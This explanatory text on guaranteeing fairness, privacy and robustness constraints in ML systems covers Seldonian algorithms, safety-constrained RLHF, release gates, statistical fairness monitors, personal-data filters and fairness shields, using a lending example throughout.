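### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas and colleagues build that test into the algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, and require that

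P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, and a(D) is the model that algorithm a produces from it. The function g measures the violation, so for the lender it could be the approval gap minus 5 points. The number δ (different from the δ in differential privacy) is the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a model that breaks the limit.

The usual design, which Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, describe, has four steps:

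1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to train a candidate model that is as accurate as possible but is also likely to pass the test in step 3.
3. Run the candidate on the second part and calculate an upper confidence bound on g.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Suppose the second part contains 5,000 men and 5,000 women, the model approves about half of them, and δ is 5 percent. The upper bound is then about 1.6 points above the observed gap. The algorithm returns a candidate with an observed gap of 3 points, whose bound is 4.6, but rejects one with a gap of 4 points, whose bound is 5.6. Step 2 should therefore target an observed gap well below 5 points. With only 500 people of each sex, the bound would be 5.2 points above the observed gap, and the algorithm would reject even a candidate with no observed gap.

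In the diabetes simulation, the Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar more common in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data. Thomas and colleagues also used records of 43,303 university students to predict grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95 percent.

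A δ of 5 percent bounds how often the whole procedure returns a model that violates the limit, not the probability that a returned model violates it. If every candidate the lender trains has a true gap just above the 5-point limit, about 5 percent of them will pass, and all of those will violate the limit.

"No Solution Found" counts as safe mathematically, but the lender still has to decide on loans the next day. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a developer might return to an earlier model, but the lender's earlier model could have a gap of 9 points. Refusing a new model protects applicants only if the fallback is better, so the lender should test the fallback against the same limit.

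### The extension to language models

Chittepu and colleagues applied the method to training from human feedback. They used a dataset in which people had compared pairs of replies separately for helpfulness and harmfulness. From these comparisons, they trained a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harmfulness. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, makes a language model as helpful as possible while trying to keep its average cost below a limit, but it gives no guarantee of success. The new method trains against a stricter condition:

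average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

Here τ is the limit, and K grows when the developer wants more confidence or has fewer samples. The researchers made K larger than a single test would need, because training checks many versions of the model against the same data, which makes the final version look safer than it is. They then tested the trained model on held-out prompts and returned it only if the upper bound on its average cost was no higher than τ.

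The researchers ran 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and δ set at 10 percent, and none returned a model that broke the limit. This only just supports the guarantee, because 30 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5 percent. That figure also assumes independent trials, but the researchers resampled the training sets from the same data. Every candidate passed its safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the method would reject a bad one.

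In a second experiment, they trained a model with 3 billion parameters under five increasingly strict limits and reserved 4,000 samples for the safety test. The new method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. They ran only one trial at each limit, so chance may explain part of the difference. The extra caution did not seem to make replies less helpful. When GPT-4 compared replies to 100 new prompts, it judged the new method more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF more helpful in 30. It judged the new method more harmless in 46 cases and Safe RLHF more harmless in 29.

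The lender could use this method to make its assistant less harmful in general, but not to enforce a rule against revealing balances. The guarantee covers average cost, so many harmless replies can outweigh one serious leak. It also depends on how accurately the cost model scores replies, and on customers' prompts continuing to resemble those in the test.

### A release gate

A release gate extends the refusal in step 4 to a whole system. It stops a new version from reaching customers until the version has passed every stated test. The lender's gate might look like this:

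| Constraint | Evidence needed to pass | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| The approval gap is at most 5 points | The whole confidence interval is at or below 5 points | Score more applications without using the results |
| Training has ε of at most 1 per customer | A privacy proof and tests of the training code | Keep the old model until engineers complete the proof |
| A 1 percent change in income moves the score by at most 0.02 for 99 percent of applicants | About 300 randomly chosen applications without a violation | Test more applications |
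| The assistant reveals another customer's balance in at most one conversation in 100,000 | Inspection of the access controls, and attacks that fail | Release to a few customers, with staff checking replies |

The last column matters because many results will be inconclusive. If the gate passes these, a team can get any model through by testing it on very few people. If the gate always blocks them, a constraint on a group with ten members in the test data could stop every release for years. Blocking also keeps the old model in use, and the evidence for that model may be no better. The lender should decide in advance how much more data to collect and who must approve a release if the result is still unclear. If it checks the result repeatedly as data arrive, it also needs a statistical test designed for repeated checks.

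Bisconti and Galisai recommend staged release when nobody knows the right threshold. The provider gives the system to a small share of users, adds safeguards and watches for early signs of harm before giving it to more people. This suits the assistant, whose failures may appear only in real conversations, but it is a slow way to measure the lender's approval gap. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply each month and the new model decides a tenth of the cases, the lender needs 50 months to collect the model's decisions on 5,000 applicants of each sex.

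For the approval gap, the lender can instead run the new model in the background on every application while the old model makes the decisions. After five months it has its 5,000 applicants of each sex, and the new model hasn't given anyone an unfair decision. This doesn't work for equal opportunity, because the lender still wouldn't know which refused applicants would have repaid.

The gate also needs a rule about which changes require new tests. Bisconti and Galisai propose that providers write this rule in advance and re-evaluate after significant changes. For the lender, every retraining should count as significant, since a new random seed alone can alter fairness and robustness, but rewording a help page probably shouldn't. Bisconti and Galisai also want laboratories to report how much their results vary between runs and between kinds of hardware, which would show when a narrow pass depends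 on the hardware used.

### Reusing the test data

Suppose a model fails the gate with an observed gap of 6 points among 5,000 men and 5,000 women. The engineers adjust it and test it again on the same people. To pass, they need to reduce the observed gap to about 3.4 points, which they can do by getting the model to approve 130 more of these women. If they study the women the model refused and tune it until it approves enough of them, the new version may pass while the gap among future applicants remains at 6 points.

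This can happen without any dishonesty. Each time the engineers keep a change because it improved the test result, they select partly for real improvement and partly for luck with this sample. The confidence interval is valid only if the model was fixed before anyone looked at the test data, so after several rounds it is too optimistic. The same problem invalidates a Seldonian guarantee. If the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the lender trains another candidate and tests it on the same held-out data, δ no longer limits the probability of a bad release.

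The simplest remedy is to keep two test sets. Engineers can use the first as often as they like. A separate team keeps the second and uses it only for release decisions. The lender can regularly replace the second set with new applications, although it needs five months to collect applications from 5,000 people of each sex.

If the lender can't wait that long, it can plan for a fixed number of attempts. Suppose it allows ten and gives each test a tenth of the usual 5 percent error rate. The gate must report only whether a version passed, and the engineers must stop at the first pass. Before each new attempt, they then learn from the test data only that the earlier versions did not pass. This keeps the chance that any bad version gets through at or below 5 percent. The test is stricter, however, because a model would need an observed gap of at most about 2.4 points to pass, instead of 3.4.

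### What organisations do

Evidence about practice is thin, but it suggests that few organisations work this way. Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, collected 65 blog posts, reports and other documents from outside academic publishing. They sorted the passages about managing fairness by the activity each one described. The five most common activities were:

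| Activity | Passages | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Training models and reducing bias | 55 | 23 |
| Monitoring and evaluation | 31 | 22 |
| Collecting and preparing data | 30 | 19 |
| Requirements and policy | 14 | 10 |
| Fairness testing | 9 | 7 |

The documents contain about six times as many passages on reducing bias in training as on testing for it. The real difference may be smaller, because some of the monitoring passages also concern evaluation. Among passages that defined fairness, 18 described it as non-discrimination or equal treatment, and 8 used a statistical criterion such as equal approval rates, which is the only kind of definition a release gate can test.

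Nguyen and colleagues conclude that organisations mostly react to bias during or after development instead of specifying limits at the start. They cite earlier research that found most industry efforts relied on checklists and team discussions. This fits the interviews in which teams wrote their fairness requirements last. But a blog post may describe what its author recommends rather than what the company does, and a company may run strict tests that it never writes about. Better evidence would be release records showing how often a failed fairness, privacy or robustness test stopped a launch, and how often a manager overruled the result.

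## Monitoring constraints after deployment

A release gate tests a model on applicants from one period, but the lender uses it on people who apply later. Distribution shift or retraining can change the approval gap. The model's own decisions can also change it, because they affect the credit histories of future applicants.

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) tracked such changes across 1.74 million operations on US veterans. The researchers trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then evaluated them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Some gaps in performance between Black and white patients, and between women and men, changed over the decade. They also kept an updated version of each model, which they recalibrated when its predicted risks stopped matching the actual rates for patients as a whole. The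 readmission model needed six recalibrations. When a fairness gap was already drifting, these updates sometimes closed it and sometimes widened it. A lender that monitors only overall accuracy could therefore make its model less fair while repairing it, and not notice.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates the effect of a lender's own decisions with a simple rule:

new credit score = old score + k × (chance of repaying − 0.5) × (probability predicted by the model)

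Suppose k is 40 points and the model predicts 0.9 for two people. One has an 80 percent chance of repaying and gains 10.8 points, while the other has a 30 percent chance and loses 7.2. A lender that closes its approval gap by overrating people who are likely to default can lower their group's credit scores and widen the gap in later years.

### What a monitor claims

A monitor observes a deployed system and reports whether a constraint holds. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, analyse monitors by treating each decision as a coin toss, where heads is an approval and the coin's bias is the probability of approval. The bias can change from one toss to the next, because the model or its applicants can change. The monitor has access only to the tosses and reports an interval that should contain the quantity of interest. To estimate the approval gap between men and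 women, it compares two series of coins, one for each group.

Suppose the lender's true gap is 2 points for ten months, then an update raises it to 12 points for the last two months of the year. Three measures of fairness give very different results:

| Measure | In the coin model | The lender's gap at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome fairness | Share of tosses that came up heads | About 4 points, depending on chance |
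| Bias fairness | Average bias of all the coins so far | 3.7 points |
| Current fairness | Bias of the latest coin | 12 points |

Outcome fairness describes the run so far, so the lender can calculate it exactly from its records, without a confidence interval or any assumptions. It is the right figure for a regulator asking how the lender treated this year's applicants. To decide whether to keep using the model, the lender needs the current gap, which it can only estimate.

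No monitor can predict what will happen in the long run without assumptions about how the coins change. Cano and colleagues prove this with a process that produces only tails up to some unknown toss and only heads afterwards. Before the switch, its record is identical to that of a process that always produces tails.

A system can also be fair on average while every run is unfair. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone picks one of two coins at random and then tosses only that coin. One coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Before the choice, the chance of heads is 50 percent, but every run is heavily biased. The lender could face the same problem if half of all training seeds produced a model that favours men by 8 points and the other half produced a model that favours women by 8 points. The average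 gap over all seeds would be zero, but applicants would face only one model at a time, and that model would have an 8-point gap.

### Intervals that stay valid

If the lender runs an independent test every day, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Daily tests that each use all the data collected so far are not independent, so false alarms accumulate more slowly. But Henzinger and colleagues show that an ordinary confidence interval for a fair coin is certain to exclude the true value eventually if the tosses continue forever.

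They distinguish two guarantees:

- Pointwise: for every time t, P(the interval at t contains the true value) ≥ 1 − δ.
- Uniform: P(the interval contains the true value at every time t) ≥ 1 − δ.

The uniform guarantee lets the lender check as often as it likes and stop at any time. One way to obtain it is to divide the permitted error δ among infinitely many checks, with each share smaller than the last so that they add up to δ, but this makes the intervals very wide. Henzinger and colleagues instead divide time into blocks that grow by a constant factor and give each block a share of δ. There are far fewer blocks than checks, so each share is larger and the intervals are narrower.

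For the approval gap, their monitor works roughly as follows:

1. Wait for a decision on one man and one woman, and pair them.
2. Score the pair +1 if the lender approved only the man, −1 if it approved only the woman, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is the approval gap.
3. Update the average. After n pairs, the new average is [(n − 1) × old average + new score]/n.
4. Calculate a margin of error, which depends only on n and δ:

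   √{4.256 × [2 ln(π ln(4n)/√6) + ln(2/δ)]/n}

5. Report the average plus or minus this margin, with a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive as in a test before release. A fail raises an alarm.

The table gives the margins in percentage points for 95 percent confidence. The ordinary interval assumes approval rates near 50 percent.

| Applicants of each sex | Ordinary interval | Pointwise monitor | Uniform monitor |
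|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 8.6 | 18.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| 50,000 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

With 1,000 applicants of each sex a month, the uniform monitor couldn't confirm after ten months that the gap was within the 5-point limit, even if the observed gap were zero. It would raise an alarm only if the observed gap exceeded 11.2 points. A lender that needs only monthly checks could get a smaller margin of error by planning 60 checks over five years, dividing the 5 percent error rate equally among them, and using ordinary confidence intervals. The margin after ten months would then be about 2.4 points. The error rate would be guaranteed only for the planned checks, but few lenders would change a scoring model between them.

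### Assumptions and speed

The paired monitor assumes that the probabilities are unknown but fixed. More generally, Henzinger and colleagues model the lender and its applicants as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one, and assume that every state keeps recurring. In their tests, the monitor observes every state, including the applicant's group, the decision and whether an approved applicant repaid. On a 2017 laptop, an update took an average of 13 microseconds for demographic parity in lending and 22 for equal opportunity. A more complicated measure of what college admissions cost students took 54. These experiments used only the pointwise version of the monitor.

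Monitoring is much harder when part of the state is hidden, as when an outside auditor sees each applicant's group and decision but no credit score. Successive decisions may then depend on something the auditor can't see. For example, if the lender alternates between strict and generous policies that each last for months, an auditor who treats decisions as independent could mistake the results of one policy for the long-run average. The monitor therefore needs an upper bound on the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the starting state to stop having much effect on the process.

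In a simulated lending example with 171 hidden states, the calculated limit on the mixing time was about 170,000 steps. After 700 million steps, the monitor's interval still included every possible gap, although its central estimate had almost settled. The researchers estimate that reaching a margin of 10 points for demographic parity would take about a trillion observations. A tighter limit on the mixing time would help a lot, but finding one requires knowledge of the system that an outside auditor may not have.

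A lender is therefore far more likely to run short of applicants than of computing time, so the speed of an update is rarely the problem.

### Detecting a recent change

A monitor that averages the whole history reacts slowly to change. Cano and colleagues describe one exception, a series of coin tosses in which each outcome shifts the next coin's bias by a known amount. The monitor can then subtract the accumulated shifts, estimate the starting bias and add the shifts back to get the current bias. A lender whose decisions affect later outcomes could use this method only if it knew the size of that effect, which it seldom does.

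The usual alternative is a sliding window that includes only recent decisions. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets an engineer write such a constraint in one line and see violations on a live chart. The paper uses it to examine content moderation in the Google Play Store in December 2025. The daily share of decisions that were automated stayed above 90 percent for Italian and English content. For German content, it often fell below 80 percent, then rose to nearly 100 percent at weekends, a pattern that a single monthly figure would not have shown.

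A shorter window detects changes sooner but contains less data. The lender's ordinary margin is 4.4 points with one month of applicants and 2.5 with three. FairMon's basic alarms compare the estimated gap with the limit without calculating a margin, so they can go off by chance. The tool can steady its estimates with a prior, an initial guess that counts as a chosen amount of earlier data. Suppose the lender approves three of the first ten women, and the prior is a 60 percent approval rate with the weight of 50 applicants. The estimate is then 55 percent instead of 30. The prior prevents an alarm based on ten people, but it also delays the alarm if the model is unfair to women.

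*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) recommends using CUSUM (cumulative sum) to monitor a model after engineers have adjusted its decision cut-offs to make it fairer. The lender might add each month's observed gap minus 7 points to a running total, never let the total fall below zero, and raise an alarm when it reaches 8. Monthly gaps of 4, 9, 10 and 11 points would give totals of 0, 2, 5 and 9, so the alarm would sound in the fourth month. A single month at 11 points would add only 4, which is not enough to raise the alarm on its own. CUSUM is good at detecting small, persistent changes, but it will eventually raise a false alarm, so the lender has to choose how often it can tolerate one. The paper reports no test of this recommendation on data from a deployed system.

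### Searching for unequal neighbours

Robustness and individual fairness concern pairs of similar inputs, so a monitor for them has to store individual decisions. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents such a monitor, Clemont. After each decision, it searches all earlier inputs for any within a chosen distance of the new one that received a different output, and reports every match for a person to examine. If the lender refuses someone who earns $40,100, Clemont might find a nearly identical applicant with an income of $40,000 whom the lender approved in March.

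One such pair proves that the model violates the constraint, provided that the same model made both decisions. Finding no such pairs shows only that the run has been consistent so far, and may mean that no two applicants were similar enough to compare. Suppose applications have ten independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two applicants count as similar if they differ by at most 0.05 on every feature. A random pair then has roughly a one in 10 billion chance of being similar, so a lender with 24,000 past applicants would almost never find a match. Real applicants are less evenly spread, but the lender should still report the number of similar pairs the monitor found as well as the number of violations.

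Gupta and colleagues tested the monitor on standard fairness datasets. Of two ordinary models trained on the COMPAS data, one produced violations for 1.8 percent of inputs and the other for 55.4 percent, while one trained on German credit data produced none. They also tested image classifiers on a mixture of original and attacked images. Training for robustness reduced violations by about 79 percent on CIFAR-10 but only 8 percent on the related CIFAR-100 dataset.

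The simplest search compares each new input with every earlier one. For 24,000 applicants, that is about 288 million comparisons, which a computer can do easily. For 10.5 million decisions, the longest sequence in the study, it would be about 55 trillion. Clemont can reduce the work by keeping older inputs in an index that lets it skip those distant from the new one. It searches recent inputs one by one and periodically moves them into the index, because rebuilding the index after every decision would be too slow.

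With one kind of index, the monitor took 0.3 to 1.2 milliseconds per decision on the fairness datasets and used at most 360 megabytes of memory. For photographs with about 150,000 values each, a check could take seconds, and memory use reached tens of gigabytes. The size of the monitored model made no difference, because Clemont examines only inputs and outputs. This means it can monitor networks far too large for the verifiers used before release.

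As when testing individual fairness before release, the lender should compare scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, or similar applicants just either side of the cut-off will trigger alarms. It also has to decide whether to compare applicants across model versions. Doing so would flag people who received different decisions only because the lender retrained its model, and those applicants may reasonably consider the difference unfair.

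### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Demographic parity depends only on the lender's decisions, so the lender can monitor it immediately. To monitor equal opportunity, it must wait to learn who repaid. Baumeister and colleagues' monitor for COMPAS has to wait two years to see whether each person reoffends. A lender that waits two years for repayment records and retrains every quarter will have replaced its model eight times before it can check the first version for equal opportunity. It could use missed payments in the first three months as an early sign of default, but these may predict default better for some groups than for others.

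A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a monitor cannot detect violations of equal opportunity from approved applicants alone. Everyone in that sample was approved, so the approval rate among repayers is 100 percent in every group, and the gap between groups is always zero, however unfair the model is.

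The lender could use a second model to predict which refused applicants would have repaid, but errors in those predictions can create or hide a gap. In the earlier table of loan outcomes, the lender approves 80 percent of repayers in both groups, so the true gap is zero. In group B, 200 repayers are approved and 50 refused. If the second model predicts that 150 of the refused applicants would have repaid, rather than 50, the approval rate among repayers appears to be 200 out of 350, or 57 percent. The measured gap is then 23 points. If the model instead underestimates repayment, it could hide a real gap.

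Valdrighi and colleagues derive conditions that rule this out. For two of the three measures they study, the true gap is certain to be within 5 points if the calculated gap and the bias from the predictions are each at most 2.5 points. The conditions for equal opportunity are stricter. To estimate the bias, they give more weight to approved people who resemble refused ones. This works only if the lender sometimes approves such people, so their training method encourages some exploratory approvals. In partly simulated tests, the method's fairness and performance were comparable to those of a method with access to every outcome. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) notes that credit models themselves are often fitted only to accepted applicants. A scoring model and a monitor built from the same records may therefore both be inaccurate for refused applicants.

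### Missing traits and rare groups

Applicants who decline to give their ethnicity may differ from those who reply. The lender could instead infer ethnicity from names and addresses, but mistakes usually make the gap look smaller. Suppose two groups are the same size and the lender puts 20 percent of each in the wrong group, regardless of the loan decision. A true gap of 8 points then appears as 4.8, which satisfies the 5-point limit. Data on more applicants would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

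Rare groups pose the opposite problem because measuring them accurately takes too long. If a group makes up 1 percent of the lender's 2,000 monthly applicants, the paired monitor would need almost 42 years to collect 10,000 applicants from that group. Davis and colleagues had data on 1.74 million operations but still limited their racial comparison to Black and white patients because the other groups were too small. Women were only 7.6 percent of the patients in 2013. The initial estimate of the gap between women and men in the share of deaths the model predicted had a confidence interval from −22.5 to 21.5 percentage points.

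These uncertainties make it hard to decide how to respond to an alarm. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* asks when a change in fairness is serious enough to pause a medical tool, since patients would also lose any benefit it provides. The lender should decide what change would justify pausing its own model before the first alarm occurs, while nobody has a reason to explain the result away.

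### Monitoring privacy

Differential privacy doesn't drift the way fairness does, because the guarantee applies to a training run that has already finished. For the same reason, monitoring only the model's replies can't confirm the value of ε.

The total privacy loss grows each time the lender retrains on the same customers' data. With four training runs a year at ε = 1, the total ε can reach 12 after three years by the simplest accounting, which raises the permitted factor from 2.7 to about 163,000. The lender can monitor the total exactly by recording every use of the data and refusing any run that would exceed the budget. The record needs no statistics, but it is only as reliable as the privacy proofs and the code behind each entry.

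The lender can also scan the assistant's replies for other customers' account numbers or for canaries planted during training. As with tests before release, a clean record is only weak evidence that the assistant would withstand a determined attacker, and the scan can miss a secret that the assistant paraphrases. If the lender had published the model's weights, other people could run the model on their own computers, and the lender would see none of those conversations. Scanning also can't undo a leak once someone has read the reply, whereas a fairness alarm can still protect later applicants.

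A fairness monitor can reveal private information. Suppose a lender's monitor displays the approval rate for men after every decision, and the rate falls from 60 percent after 100 men to 59.4 percent after 101. Anyone who knows who applied last can tell that the lender refused him. The lender can reduce this risk by publishing results less often and adding noise, but alarms will then be slower and less precise. Baumeister and colleagues plan to add formal privacy protection to FairMon, because fairness monitoring often depends on sensitive personal data. Clemont poses a larger risk, since it has to keep every past application for comparison and gives reviewers the details of similar applicants.

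## Guardrails that block or change outputs

A guardrail checks each output before it takes effect, and can block it, change it or redirect it to staff. For example, the lender could scan every reply from its assistant for account numbers and hold back any that contain a number belonging to someone other than the logged-in customer. A monitor can report that the assistant has revealed an account balance, but only after the customer has read the reply.

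Training can also make such replies rarer, but the model may still produce them, and how often it does can change whenever the lender retrains it. A guardrail is separate software that engineers can inspect, test and replace without changing the model, but it can stop only the violations it detects.

### What a guardrail can enforce

| Constraint applies to | What the guardrail needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
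| One output | The output | Block a reply that contains another customer's account number |
| Two runs | A second run on an altered input | Score an application again with income changed by 1 percent, and send it to staff if the score moves by more than 0.02 |
| A population | A record of earlier decisions | Reverse some decisions to keep the approval gap within its limit |
| The training procedure | Nothing available at this stage is enough | A filter can hide some leaks, but ε stays the same |

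A guardrail that limits the approval gap to 5 points has to keep a running count of decisions, because a single refusal doesn't show whether the gap exceeds the limit. A guardrail also can't undo a loss of privacy that happened during training. If the assistant has memorised customers' phone numbers, a filter can remove them from replies, but anyone who obtains the model's weights can run the model without the filter.

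### The arithmetic of filter errors

Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 replies break a rule. A filter catches 95 percent of these violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other replies.

| | Breaks the rule | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Released | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |

The filter removes 19 out of 20 violations, but two-thirds of the replies it flags are harmless because harmless replies are much more common. That share grows as violations become rarer. If one reply in 10,000 breaks the rule, a million replies contain 100 violations. The filter catches 95 and misses five, which would satisfy a limit of one in 100,000, but it also flags about 20,000 harmless replies.

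Reducing the false-positive rate from 2 to 0.1 percent would cut the 198 wrongly flagged replies to about 10. But a filter that flags fewer replies usually also misses more of those it should catch, so a catch rate is of little use without the false-positive rate. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) therefore sets each detector of personally identifiable information (PII) to a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent on chatbot conversations before comparing them.

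The 95 percent catch rate also applies only to the kind of replies used to measure it. The rate may be much lower against someone deliberately trying to evade the filter.

### How well personal-data filters work

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small model that labels each token in a text as one of eight kinds of private information or as none. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found 98 percent of the private tokens in one synthetic benchmark. On a dataset of synthetic medical and legal questions, it found 79.5 percent. Only 41 percent of the tokens it flagged there were labeled private, partly because the dataset counts only the questioner's own details as private. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the dataset's training examples raised both figures to about 96 percent.

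The filter also relies heavily on context. It found 92 percent of phone numbers when the preceding words explained what the number was, but 32 percent when the number appeared alone. A lender should therefore test a filter on its own conversations. A separate evaluation, *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), tested the filter on 32 benchmarks and found it strongest on e-mail addresses and phone numbers and weakest on people's names and postal addresses.

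A filter that misses few names can still leave at least one in many documents. If a narrative contains 30 names and a filter independently catches 98 percent of names, at least one will remain 45 percent of the time (1 − 0.98³⁰). *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) tested filters on 1,067 police narratives. California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from such narratives without seeing names, skin colour or explicit mentions of race. At least one name remained in 66.6 percent of the narratives after Privacy Filter processed them, compared with 71.3 percent for Microsoft's Presidio and 2.1 percent for bc2, the researchers' own tool, which uses a large language model.

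The comparison probably makes bc2 look better than it is, because the researchers improved it using the same narratives. Privacy Filter is also meant to find the names of private individuals, so it may have left some other names in place by design.

A filter can fully meet its specification and still fail to achieve its purpose. Walia and colleagues estimated how well someone could infer a suspect's race from the clues that remain after redaction. They gave a statistical model pairs of reports from the same county, one about a white suspect and one about a non-white suspect. Using every clue, the model identified which was which 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Without the clues that California requires prosecutors to remove, it was still right 70 percent of the time. Removing locations, hairstyles and eye colour as well, as bc2 does, reduced this to 63 percent.

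Ordinary programming errors can also make a guardrail fail. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) audited a tool that removes identifying details from CVs before scoring them. The tool failed to detect any part of a name with a middle initial, such as "Ada K. Lovelace". After a fix, it removed 96.6 percent of surnames, 87.9 percent of phone numbers and every e-mail address from 300 CVs.

### Errors that differ between groups

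A filter's average catch rate can hide poor protection for a minority. Suppose a filter catches 97 percent of leaks affecting 80 percent of the lender's customers, and 87 percent of leaks affecting the rest. The average is 95 percent, but the smaller group's leaks get through more than four times as often.

Privacy Filter's catch rate varies widely between languages. In one of de Bourcy and colleagues' tests, it found 95.6 percent of private information in English, but in eleven other languages it found between 71.5 percent (Turkish) and 82.1 percent (Korean).

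Older studies found differences by ethnicity. *Behind the Mask* (2022) tested name-masking tools and found that they most often missed names associated with Black women, with error rates averaging 13.7 percent above those for the whole dataset. *In the Name of Fairness* (2023) tested tools that remove names from medical records and found clearer gaps by race and name popularity than by gender. But the tool that caught the most names also had relatively small gaps, so better overall protection need not mean worse protection for minorities.

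These results may not hold for current filters. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, but they report its results by language, not by ethnicity. The lender should measure the catch rate for each group, which amounts to an equal-opportunity test of the filter. It should also compare false alarms across groups, because customers get worse service when the filter keeps blocking harmless replies.

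### Fairness shields

Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, present a guardrail for limits on groups. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the model's recommendation and the cost of reversing it, then makes the final decision. Over a fixed horizon of T applicants, it solves this problem:

minimise E[total cost of reversals]

subject to |approval rate of A − approval rate of B| ≤ κ after T decisions, for every possible sequence of applicants

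Here κ is the limit. The software calculates the solution backwards from the last applicant:

1. List every possible final record, meaning the number of applicants and approvals in each group. Give a record the value 0 if its gap is within κ, and infinity if it is not.
2. Go back one decision. For each kind of applicant x who might come next, with reversal cost c, find the cheaper option:

   min{v(record if the shield keeps the decision), c + v(record if it reverses it)}

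3. Average these costs, weighting each kind of applicant by its probability θ(x). The result is the value v of the earlier record.
4. Repeat until the first applicant.

During use, the shield looks up the current record and takes the option with the lower value. Any option that could leave it unable to meet the limit has an infinite value, so the shield does not take it. The calculation took about one second for demographic parity over 100 applicants.

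The method assumes the lender knows every applicant's group, fixes the horizon in advance and faces a constant mix of applicants. If the lender's estimate of this mix is poor, the shield may make costlier reversals than necessary. *Towards Responsible AI* explains that the guarantee still holds if the estimate includes the same kinds of applicants as the real population. For equal opportunity, the shield also needs to receive, after each decision, data on whether the applicant would have repaid, which a lender can't observe for people it refuses.

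The researchers tested models on four datasets with limits from 5 to 20 points. Without a shield, the models broke the limit in 44 percent of cases for demographic parity and 65 percent for equal opportunity. With a shield, they never broke it at the end of the horizon, although the gap could be larger before then. The loss of accuracy varied greatly. With a 10-point limit on the gap between men and women in German credit data, it was 0.3 to 1.4 percent for demographic parity and 52 to 54 percent for equal opportunity.

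Some of the violations probably came from chance instead of biased models. If 50 men and 50 women each have a 50 percent chance of approval, the gap between the two groups' approval rates exceeds 10 percentage points more than a quarter of the time. A shield reverses decisions to correct gaps that arise by chance as well as gaps caused by bias.

### When a decision depends on earlier applicants

Suppose a shield enforces a 15-point limit over 20 applicants. Ten men have applied, and six of them have received loans. Nine women have applied, and the last applicant is also a woman.

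| Women approved so far | Gap if the lender approves her | Gap if it refuses her | What the shield does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 10 points | 20 points | Approves her |
| 5 of 9 | 0 points | 10 points | Keeps the model's decision |
| 7 of 9 | 20 points | 10 points | Refuses her |

Her application is the same in every row, but her result depends on earlier applicants. The shield also uses her sex to decide, so it can violate individual fairness while enforcing group fairness. A larger penalty for reversing confident decisions would shift most reversals to borderline applicants, but it wouldn't help her in the last row, where refusing her is the only way to meet the limit.

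The researchers' example is a company that hires a customer-service team and needs a balance of two languages. Past hires matter because the value of another French speaker depends on who is already on the team. One person's ability to repay a loan doesn't depend on other applicants, so a shield is harder to justify for a lender. In their broader analysis of monitoring and enforcement, Cano and colleagues mention the gentler option of giving each group its own score cut-off. Everyone in a group would then face the same rule, but the lender would still be using a protected trait, and a particular run could still break the limit.

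Restarting the shield every quarter can also leave a large gap in approval rates over a longer period. Suppose the lender approves 9 of 90 men and 1 of 10 women in the first quarter, then 9 of 10 men and 81 of 90 women in the second. Approval rates are equal within each quarter, but over both quarters the lender has approved 18 percent of men and 82 percent of women. A dynamic shield avoids this by recalculating its plan each period from the full record, provided that enough people from each group apply.

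Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, replace forced reversals with random ones that become more likely as the imbalance grows. Suppose two companies pay equally for advertising and should each get half of the slots. One version of the shield replaces the leading company's next advert with probability

4 × (its share so far − 0.5)²

This is 4 percent when the company has had 60 percent of the slots, and 36 percent when it has had 80 percent. The method keeps the share within a permitted range with high probability and moves it towards a stricter target in the long run. The guarantees are weaker if the underlying model changes.

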